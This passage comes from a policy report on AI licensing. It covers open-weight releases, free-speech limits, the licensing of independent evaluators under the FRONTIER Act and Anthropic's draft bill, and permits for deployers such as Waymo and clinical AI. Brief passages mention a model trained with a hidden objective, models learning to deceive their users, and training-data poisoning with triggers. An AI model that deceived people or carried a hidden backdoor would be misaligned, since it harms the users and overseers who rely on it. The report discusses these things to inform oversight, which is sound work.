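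A license requirement can reach foreign developers if it applies to sales as well as to domestic companies. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer covers any entity in US interstate or foreign commerce, and many foreign companies want American customers. But that doesn't give the government leverage over a foreign developer who gives a model away.

Delay can be useful even if a foreign developer will eventually publish an equally dangerous model. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a few months' warning lets companies repair the flaws before criminals have copies of the model. Delay helps much less if nobody uses the time for defense.

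A stop order is also least effective after an open-weight release. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates, its successors and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the weights.

The bill doesn't ensure that officials hear of such a release in time. A developer must publish its report on a new model before deployment or "concurrently with" it, so the Secretary might first read the report when people are already downloading the model. Officials may have learned something from earlier risk summaries, but those don't have to include plans for a release.

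The case for requiring permission before release is much stronger for published weights than for a model offered through a website. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, so regulators can reasonably risk allowing its release and halting it later if necessary. The developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. A law could rely on stop orders for hosted models but require approval, or at least a waiting period, before anyone releases the weights of a model above the frontier threshold.

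That rule would heavily burden developers whose whole business is open models. It could also hinder researchers, many of whom study published weights because no company will give them similar access to its own. A regulator could limit the harm by exempting models that are no more capable than those already available for download. Releasing them would add little danger, and relative capability is easier to test than safety in general.

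### Free speech

US courts are especially hostile to laws that require permission before people may speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proving a film unlawful, that any restraint before a court ruling must be brief, and that the ruling must come promptly. If releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing law that sets no deadline for the regulator's decision would probably fail this test.

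In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export license before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The ruling isn't binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government loosened its rules before the judges reached a new decision. It still shows how a court might reason about a license for publishing model weights.

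Model weights differ from source code because programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, whereas nobody can read billions of numerical weights. A government could also argue that it is regulating what a model does, such as breaking into computers, rather than any opinion it expresses. US courts generally allow more regulation of conduct than of speech, even if the conduct involves some speech. This argument is strongest for training and internal testing, where the developer isn't publishing anything.

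A US licensing law would be hardest to defend in court if licenses depended on what a chatbot says. China's filing system, which reviews politically sensitive answers, could hardly survive a legal challenge in the US. A licensing law would be easier to defend if it listed the dangerous abilities officials may consider and barred them from considering anything else.

Anthropic's draft would satisfy *Freedman* most easily, because the government must first go to court and prove its case. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are more open to challenge, since a model could be off the market for 45 days before a court could review the order. A 30-day waiting period would be more likely to survive a challenge if the government had to seek a court order before the period ended and the judge had to rule quickly.

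## Should the evaluators of frontier models be licensed?

A government that wants to license models, or only to stop dangerous ones, needs people who can tell which models are dangerous. Few officials can, so several recent bills give much of the work to outside evaluators. But officials can't easily tell a good evaluator from a bad one either, because a careful evaluation and a careless one may both produce a report that finds no danger.

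The market for evaluations has a harder version of Akerlof's problem. People who buy a used car want a good one, but a developer may prefer a poor evaluation because a thorough evaluator charges more, takes up more staff time and finds more faults. A voluntary certificate for evaluators would therefore achieve little unless governments, insurers or customers refused to accept reports from uncertified evaluators.

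### Two bills and two tiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, only IVOs, which judge very large developers' safeguards, need a license. The U.S. House text still sets some conditions for the unlicensed firms that audit large developers' compliance each year. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Asking less of this auditor than of an IVO is reasonable because checking compliance takes less judgment.

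The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would put evaluators in the registration tier. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take money from the lab they checked, as long as it didn't depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

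Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected, in a comment quoted by Hashim, that auditors would inevitably compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) also criticised the discussion draft that preceded the rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

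Anthropic had earlier asked for more than its draft contains. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they had funding and access to models. It also suggested that policymakers could start with lighter rules and adapt them as evaluation matures.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to the criticism in October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his response. Cimino said the draft turned the company's framework into legislative language but left out some things the company wants passed. He promised to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators.

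The best argument for starting with light regulation is that nobody yet knows what a good standard for evaluators would contain, so an early one might lock in weak methods. Officials should still have the power to write a standard, but they should be able to revise it often. Nat Purser of AVERI similarly told Hashim that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

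Weak evaluations would also do more damage under Anthropic's draft than under most laws. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator the lab had picked would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. If that evaluator were lenient, the department would have little evidence to present in court.

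### Getting an IVO license

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the licensing rules to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days after enactment to write them. The Act itself requires an applicant to explain in its plan which tests and measures it will use, how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The applicant must also name its subcontractors and describe the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the work.

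Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must then find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Read literally, the second finding is close to impossible, since no known test can ensure this, and an official who read it that way might license nobody. The requirement that very large developers hire an IVO would then never take effect, because it begins only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. A more workable regulation would have the Under Secretary compare the plan with the best methods available.

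To show independence, IVOs would have to disclose their funding and audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. But each developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it. The bill bans fees that depend on the result only for unlicensed auditors. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the regulations, so the statute itself has weaker safeguards for IVOs, even though their job is harder.

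A licensed IVO would have a right of access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back a bad one. Once the developer had responded to the recommendations, the IVO would have seven days to state whether the planned corrections were adequate. It would also have to report within seven days any new information that undermined an earlier favorable finding. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider a stop order.

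The license would also protect the IVO from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's rules could not be held liable for willful misconduct. This protection would make it easier for small organizations to take on the work, since no evaluator could pay for a catastrophe. But it would also remove most of the incentive to be careful that lawsuits normally provide.

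That leaves the threat of losing the license. The Under Secretary must revoke it if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if it neglected its legal duties. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license if new technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete. The most unusual ground for revocation is that models turn out to have inadequate protection.

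### When a verified model fails

Under that rule, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license on finding that models it verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its license only by showing that it reported the fault and recommended adequate corrections, and that the fault remained because the developer didn't make them. The rule applies even if nobody has been hurt, which is sensible, because officials would otherwise have to wait for a catastrophe to learn that an IVO was bad at its job. But an IVO that used the best methods available and still missed a fault would also lose its license.

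Whether this makes IVOs careful can be worked out in the same way as Shavell's problem of companies that can't pay for the harm they do. Let x be what an IVO spends on testing, m(x) the probability that it misses a serious fault, d the chance that officials later discover the miss, and V the value of the license to its holder. The IVO minimizes

x + m(x) · d · V,

whereas society would want it to minimize

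x + m(x) · H,

where H is the average harm from a missed fault. An IVO will test too little if d · V is smaller than H, as it almost certainly is for a catastrophe.

Suppose a license is worth $40 million in future income, and an IVO loses it if officials discover that it missed a fault. If they discover half of all misses, each miss costs the IVO $20 million on average. Another round of testing would cost $3 million and cut the chance of a miss from 20% to 10%. This would reduce the IVO's expected loss by only $2 million, so it skips the tests. If a missed fault did $1 billion of harm on average, the same tests would have reduced the public's expected loss by $100 million.

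Warnings are different because they cost the IVO almost nothing, while the developer bears the expense of acting on them. The rule penalizes an IVO for missing a fault but not for raising a false alarm, and it protects the IVO only if its client ignored a recommendation. An IVO would therefore be safest if it always recommended more than its client was willing to do. Its reports might then fill up with minor and doubtful warnings, making the serious ones harder to find.

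Developers would push in the opposite direction, since they could replace an IVO that asked for too much. IVOs would probably do too little expensive testing and issue too many cheap warnings, though only as many as clients would tolerate. If officials assigned the IVOs instead, clients would have less influence and excessive caution would become the bigger worry.

The rule could also drive good evaluators away. Suppose that even a careful IVO has a 5% chance each year, for each client, of missing a fault that officials later discover. Its chance of keeping its license for five years is 77% with one client and 36% with four. An IVO could reduce the risk by working for a single developer, but it would then depend on that developer for all its IVO income, and the bill is meant to keep evaluators independent.

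Officials may hesitate to revoke a license if only two or three organizations hold one. In accounting, the number of giant firms fell from five to four when Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade taxes, prosecutors settled for a fine and restrictions instead of taking the firm to trial. Many observers concluded that prosecutors couldn't risk losing another firm. If revocation is the only penalty available, an independent verification organization that believes it is too important to lose has little reason to fear it.

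A better rule would let an IVO keep its license if its methods met the standard of the time, and would give officials lesser penalties, such as fines or a ban on new clients. The bill may leave room for this, because it requires the Under Secretary to define when an IVO's conduct calls for "corrective action or loss of license", but it also makes revocation mandatory on every ground it lists.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

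The most direct test of how to make auditors honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit by a firm that its pollution board had approved. In this report's terms, the auditors were licensed. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the pollution board on more than 400 factories, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the factories kept the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

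Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited then polluted less, and the worst polluters made the biggest reductions.

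Some licensed audit firms worked under both systems during the experiment. They reported more honestly under the reformed one, where they didn't depend on the factory for work and knew that someone might check their reports. A difference in the quality of the firms therefore can't explain the improvement.

Reputation seems to have given auditors some reason to be honest even under the ordinary system. In a companion paper, the same economists found signs that more accurate auditors earned higher fees, and that factories using them paid fewer heavy penalties. So Bullock's race to the bottom may leave a few good evaluators in business. In Gujarat, though, there were too few accurate auditors to make the whole system reliable.

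The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The checks may also work less well for AI, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas a second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and see whether the first one lied.

### The certifier in the breast implant scandal

The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, shows how a licensed certifier can fail without being corrupt. Under EU law, PIP needed approval from a "notified body", a private organization that a national government has authorized to certify medical devices. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland and paid for the inspections.

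For years PIP secretly filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave the staff time to hide the evidence. It never tested the implants or examined the business records, which might have revealed what PIP was buying. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

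The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or look at a manufacturer's business records, though it did have to act on signs that something was wrong. TÜV Rheinland's license showed that it was qualified to inspect PIP, but the law didn't require it to inspect in a way that would catch a fraud. Although a single case can't show how often certifiers fail, this one shows that an evaluator needs the right to arrive unannounced and to check what a company says against its records. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs access "upon request" to records and systems, which is broad enough for this, but it doesn't require surprise checks.

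### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Anyone in the United States could publish ratings, but many financial rules counted only ratings from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had recognized. For those purposes, recognition worked like a license, and it protected the few agencies that had it, which mergers had reduced to three by the early 2000s.

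The credit rating agencies earned most of their money from the companies whose debts they rated. A bank that wanted a high rating for a bundle of mortgages could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. An unexpected fall in house prices explains some of the downgrades, so the figure doesn't measure only the effect of the conflict of interest.

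Older bond ratings better isolate the effect of who pays. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's kept charging investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found in 2012 that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did during those years. When Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers too, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The agencies' official status can't explain this pattern, because most of the period came before the SEC began recognizing rating agencies in 1975.

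More competition didn't improve credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, the third big agency, from the mid-1990s. Where Fitch had gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less accurately. This supports Bullock's prediction. It also means that letting in more IVOs won't by itself raise standards as long as the developer chooses the IVO.

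In 2006, Congress created a formal registration process for credit rating agencies and gave the SEC more power to oversee them. The same law barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Anthropic's draft has a similar gap, because officials would know who the evaluators were but couldn't set a minimum standard for their work.

### Inspecting the accountants

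Arthur Andersen's accountants had state licenses when they approved Enron's misleading accounts. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. After Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted such consulting and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors of companies listed in the United States. The board inspects the biggest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Firms "register" with the board, but this is in effect another license, because the board can reject an application or expel a firm.

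Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so this reform is mostly evidence of what inspection can do. Some foreign governments long refused to let the board's inspectors in, even though accounting firms in those countries had registered with the board and audited companies listed in the United States. In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign firms that the board could inspect. The firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Registration can't account for the difference, because all the firms had the same registration. But these are indirect measures of quality, and countries that blocked inspectors may differ in other ways.

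Inspection can be corrupted too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, some of them from former board employees whom the firm had hired. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An agency that inspects IVOs would face the same risk, because evaluators and AI companies would want to hire its staff for their skills.

| Evaluators | Did they need official approval? | Who chose and paid them? | Did anyone check their work? | Result |
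|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat pollution auditors, ordinary system | Yes | The factory | Rarely | Reported 7% of factories over the dust limit, when 59% were |
| Gujarat pollution auditors, reformed system | Yes | Researchers assigned them and paid from a central fund | Yes, by repeating measurements | 80% fewer false passes |
| PIP's certifier | Yes | The manufacturer | Government supervision did not catch the failure | Missed a fraud that lasted for years |
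| Credit rating agencies before 2008 | Only for ratings used in financial rules | The borrower | Very little | Top ratings for many mortgage securities that later failed |
| Auditors of US-listed companies after 2002 | Yes | The company | Yes, except where foreign governments refused | Better signs of quality where inspectors had access |

None of these studies compares licensed evaluators with otherwise similar unlicensed ones, so the effect of the license alone is unknown. But officially approved evaluators did poor work in Gujarat, at PIP and at Enron, and the clearest improvements came from changing who hired evaluators and who checked them. A license that changes neither would probably achieve little. Inspections do need a penalty, however, and the strongest available is to bar an evaluator from the work, a power that turns a register into a license.

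The FRONTIER Act provides a basic check on evaluators by letting the Under Secretary order another assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Regulators could order these assessments at random instead of waiting until they suspect a problem. They could also give evaluators a model with a fault that only the regulators know about and see who finds it. This would give regulators a right answer to compare findings against, which ordinary evaluations lack. Including some models with no fault would also measure false alarms.

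The bill lets developers keep choosing their own IVO, though the Gujarat and rating-agency evidence suggests that ending this choice is the more important reform. In 2010 the Senate voted to have an independent board assign a credit rating agency to each new mortgage-based security, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Random yearly assignment would suit AI badly, because an evaluator needs months to learn how a developer's systems work. The Under Secretary could instead assign each IVO to a developer for a fixed term of perhaps three years and pay it from a levy on developers.

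### Evaluators already inside the labs

Some evaluators already have much better access than outsiders had a few years ago. Anthropic is giving a team of six METR staff the kind of access its own employees have, on terms it set out in October in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company compares them to examiners stationed inside a bank. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

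OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

What an evaluator can find depends on its access to the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. This was a very small test, with four teams and one model, but a license wouldn't have helped the fourth team unless it included a right of access, as licenses under the FRONTIER Act do.

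Government bank examiners stay whether or not the bank likes their findings, whereas the evaluator METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. National banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, which suggests that examiners can acceptably take money from the company they examine if it can neither choose them nor withhold the fee. Letting companies choose their examiner causes problems. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being lenient, and three years later Congress voted to abolish that office.

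Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among them. Compulsory access strengthens the case for licensing. These evaluators could see a developer's most valuable secrets, perhaps including unreleased weights, so a developer can fairly ask the government to vet any evaluator it has to admit. Self-certification wouldn't give it that assurance.

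### Would licensing shrink a small field?

METR appears on both companies' lists, which shows how few organizations can do this work. The field is also small in headcount, since seven developers would need only 42 people in total if each used a team the size of METR's at Anthropic. Losing one or two organizations could leave some developers without an evaluator. Once the first license had triggered the FRONTIER Act's deadline, a very large developer could break the law simply because no IVO had time for it.

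A test of independence that barred any past or present link to an AI company could rule out some of the best candidates, and few experts would pass it. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. A better rule would ban financial ties to the developer under assessment and to its direct rivals, and would treat a former job as a conflict only for a few years.

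Stricter licensing has reduced the number of evaluators in other fields, though the loss isn't always bad. DeFond and Lennox counted more than 600 small accounting firms that stopped auditing US-listed companies after the 2002 reform. The firms that left had been worse than those that stayed, and their former clients seem to have got better audits afterward.

Europe's reform after the PIP scandal went less smoothly. New rules made every certifier of medical devices qualify again under tougher standards. Only about 20 had done so when the rules took effect in May 2021, and manufacturers faced long waits. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for many existing devices, in some cases to the end of 2028, because there weren't enough certifiers. Accounting had thousands of firms, so it could lose hundreds without a shortage. AI evaluation is much closer to medical device certification in Europe,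 and it has no existing certificates to rely on while evaluators qualify.

Licensing could also attract evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would guarantee IVOs work from the richest developers, give them a right to see what they need and protect them from ruinous lawsuits. Small specialists could work as subcontractors under another organization's license, but would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. Only the IVO's assessments would require a license, so others could keep testing models with a developer's consent, though some developers might stop inviting them after satisfying the law. The bill would at least reveal a shortage, because the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and the barriers to entering the market.

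Compliance audits could train more evaluators before anyone needs an IVO. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An accounting or security firm could learn to check compliance sooner than to judge a model's risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to override the Illinois law, among others. But that version would have required similar audits nationwide within about a year of enactment, and these could also have trained evaluators.

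A first license could then be fairly easy to get. An applicant could show a record of competent audits, pass a test with planted faults, and start by auditing one developer under close inspection. The Under Secretary could expand the license as results came in. The midwifery laws offer some support for this, since even simple entry requirements seem to have saved lives. An easy entry test would be dangerous, though, if developers could choose the most lenient IVO and nobody repeated its work.

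## Which tier suits the organizations that deploy the models?

A government could examine every frontier developer and every evaluator, because there are few of them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US companies building frontier systems at five to ten. Deployers include hospitals, banks, law firms, schools and shops, and no agency could examine them all.

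Deployers usually cause harm that is more local than a catastrophe and easier to trace. In 2023, for example, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The court knew who had filed the brief, and the lawyers could pay. In Shavell's terms, q and y are both high, so the threat of a lawsuit or a fine gives most deployers a stronger reason to be careful than it gives a developer whose model might cause a pandemic.

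Many deployers already hold licenses. A legislature that wants banks or hospitals to use AI more safely can often add a condition to an existing license instead of creating a new one. The officials who enforce the condition will know banking or medicine, though they may know little about AI.

### Regulating uses instead of models

People who prefer to regulate how models are used argue that the danger of a general-purpose model depends on the job someone gives it. The same model can plan a dinner or screen loan applications, and a rule about lending applies only to the loan screening. Under this approach, developers can experiment without a license.

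Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such rules would be light. They examine HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and health care. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. (Their example is a small business, which they acknowledge the bill exempted, but a larger employer would have faced the same problem.) Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such paperwork to discourage companies from adopting AI and to leave decisions about it to senior managers, when useful applications tend to come from experiments by employees lower in the company.

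Their stronger objection is that some faults enter a model during training, where its users can neither see nor fix them. If a model has learned to deceive people, a rule requiring its users to prevent deception achieves little, since they may be the people it deceives. An attacker could also plant malicious text in the training data that makes the model misbehave later in response to a particular trigger. Every business that relies on the model would be exposed.

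Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use different software, and each program has a 1% chance per year of a dangerous failure. About ten hospitals will have a failure in a typical year, and their neighbors can take the patients. If all 1,000 use one model with the same 1% chance, the long-run average is still ten hospitals a year, but all of them fail together about one year in 100 and none fail in the other years. A regulator that inspects one hospital at a time would see no difference between these situations. Making 1,000 hospitals search for the same fault would also be wasteful, because an evaluator with access to the weights could search for it once.

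Hadfield compares general-purpose models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through rules on appliances. That comparison suggests that a developer should answer for faults that affect every customer, and a deployer for what only it controls, such as which patients the model advises, what software it can operate and whether anyone checks its work. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want frontier rules to apply mainly to large developers, accept that some rules on use are warranted. Such rules are most likely to work where the use is narrow and someone can count the harm, as with driverless cars.

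### Waymo's permit

Waymo, the robotaxi company, develops its driving system and also runs the taxis, so it is both a developer and a deployer. In California it needs a deployment permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The permit is a license in Friedman's sense, because under its regulations the department must approve an application before issuing a permit.

Companies earn permission in stages, first to test with a human safety driver, then to test without one, and finally to deploy. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, cars and other light vehicles must log 50,000 test miles before moving up a stage. The miles with a safety driver must cover the whole "operational design domain", the roads and conditions in which the company wants to operate.

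That test can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one in about 265,000 miles. A car with that crash rate would have an 83% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car with twice that rate would have a 69% chance. The entry test can screen out hopeless systems, but a company can gather good evidence on safety only after it has permission to drive much further.

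Waymo now has a lot of that evidence. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. That is 82% fewer than its estimate for human drivers, and it reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death. The 82% figure adjusts the human rate upward because drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

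IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate study from a research institute that US insurers fund, supports the general picture. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police. The second figure varied from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't disclose how far their cars drive. California can now fix this because its rules, according to The Robot Report, require companies to supply mileage data. A regulator that issues permits can make supplying such data a condition of the permit.

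### The freeway order

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back. On November 11 the DMV amended Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

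Nobody was hurt, and Waymo's crash statistics don't contradict the DMV. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't compare its cars with human drivers there. A car that enters a closed lane also endangers road workers even if it hits no one, and crash counts leave out such near misses. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, quoted in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), adds that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles may reflect a system that no longer exists.

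Because the DMV could restrict part of the permit, Waymo kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A complete ban might have caused more injuries than it prevented. If the average ride is five miles and every passenger would otherwise have gone the same distance in a human-driven car, then by Waymo's figures, stopping the city service would have led to nearly eight more injury crashes a week.

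The state treated Cruise, a rival company, more harshly. Nusca (2026) recalls in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. The DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up the robotaxi business the following year. A partial restriction makes sense only if the regulator can trust what the company reports about the rest of its service. Under the new rules, the DMV can impose partial restrictions, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather.

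The system's weak point is deciding when a problem has been solved. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into construction zones. It resumed the rides from late July, but the incursions continued. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV hasn't given a timetable.

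Regulators could grant other deployers permission in the same way. A hospital regulator might at first let a model only summarize records, then let it order drugs after a year of good results. This works only for errors frequent enough to measure, so it would do little to prevent a rare catastrophe.

### Should clinical AI hold a medical license?

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), by Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, suggests adapting the staged licensing of doctors to clinical AI. A system would pass an examination, practice under supervision, receive a license for a limited range of work and stay under review. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

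Exams reveal less about a model than about a medical student. A student who passes has usually also spent years with patients, so the score is a sign of other skills the exam didn't test. A model can know the answers without those skills. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and what to do. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Those using the models often left out important details or missed the right suggestion among several. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but the result suggests that a regulator should test the whole service with real patients, not only the model.

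Utah has tried something close to that. In January 2026 the state's Department of Commerce announced a trial in which Doctronic, a telehealth company, could let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The trial covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, ADHD drugs and injections. The system can't start a patient on a new drug, and it passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system can renew drugs in that class without their review.

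Like 50,000 test miles, 250 renewals is a modest test. If the physicians found no errors, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below 1.2%, so 100,000 later renewals might still include as many as 1,200 mistakes. How much this matters depends on what would happen to patients without the system. Doctors make mistakes with renewals too, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure pills. A good trial would compare the system with ordinary care and keep checking a random sample of renewals after the first 250.

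### Protecting patients or protecting doctors

Established professions have an interest in how these experiments turn out. In August 2025 Illinois made it illegal for AI to provide therapy. Licensed therapists may use it for administrative work and other support, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions or treat clients directly, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000. The state's association of social workers backed the law. Legislators had reason for concern, because chatbots had encouraged some distressed users to harm themselves. But an AI service can't qualify to provide therapy under the law, however good its results, and some of the people the law protects can't find or afford a human therapist.

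Research on nurses gives some reason to doubt such rules, since limits on what nurse practitioners may do have often raised costs without making care measurably safer. But those nurses had trained for years and held their own licenses, so the results don't show that an untested chatbot would do as well. A fairer rule would let newcomers earn permission through a test based on patient outcomes. Utah's trial is closer to this than the Illinois law is.

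California has chosen a lighter tier for one part of the problem. Since January 2026, a law known as AB 489 has barred companies from using titles, letters or phrases that suggest an AI system's advice comes from a licensed health professional. The law restricts the use of the title but not the activity, which is roughly how Friedman described certification. It helps patients who would choose differently if they knew they were talking to software, but not those who already know and have no alternative.

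Licensing the AI system as a practitioner would also shift blame away from anyone who can pay, unless the law made a company liable in the physician's place. A physician who harms a patient can lose money, reputation and a career, but software has none of these. In Utah, Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI system, so a harmed patient at least has someone to claim from. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal also held a company responsible for its AI system, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay.

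Keeping a doctor formally in charge isn't a complete answer either. If a clinic expects one physician to approve 60 recommendations an hour, the physician has a minute for each, which is too little to check them properly. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely control. Liability should fall at least partly on the clinic, which sets the pace, and on the developer if the fault was in the model.

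### Registering public bodies

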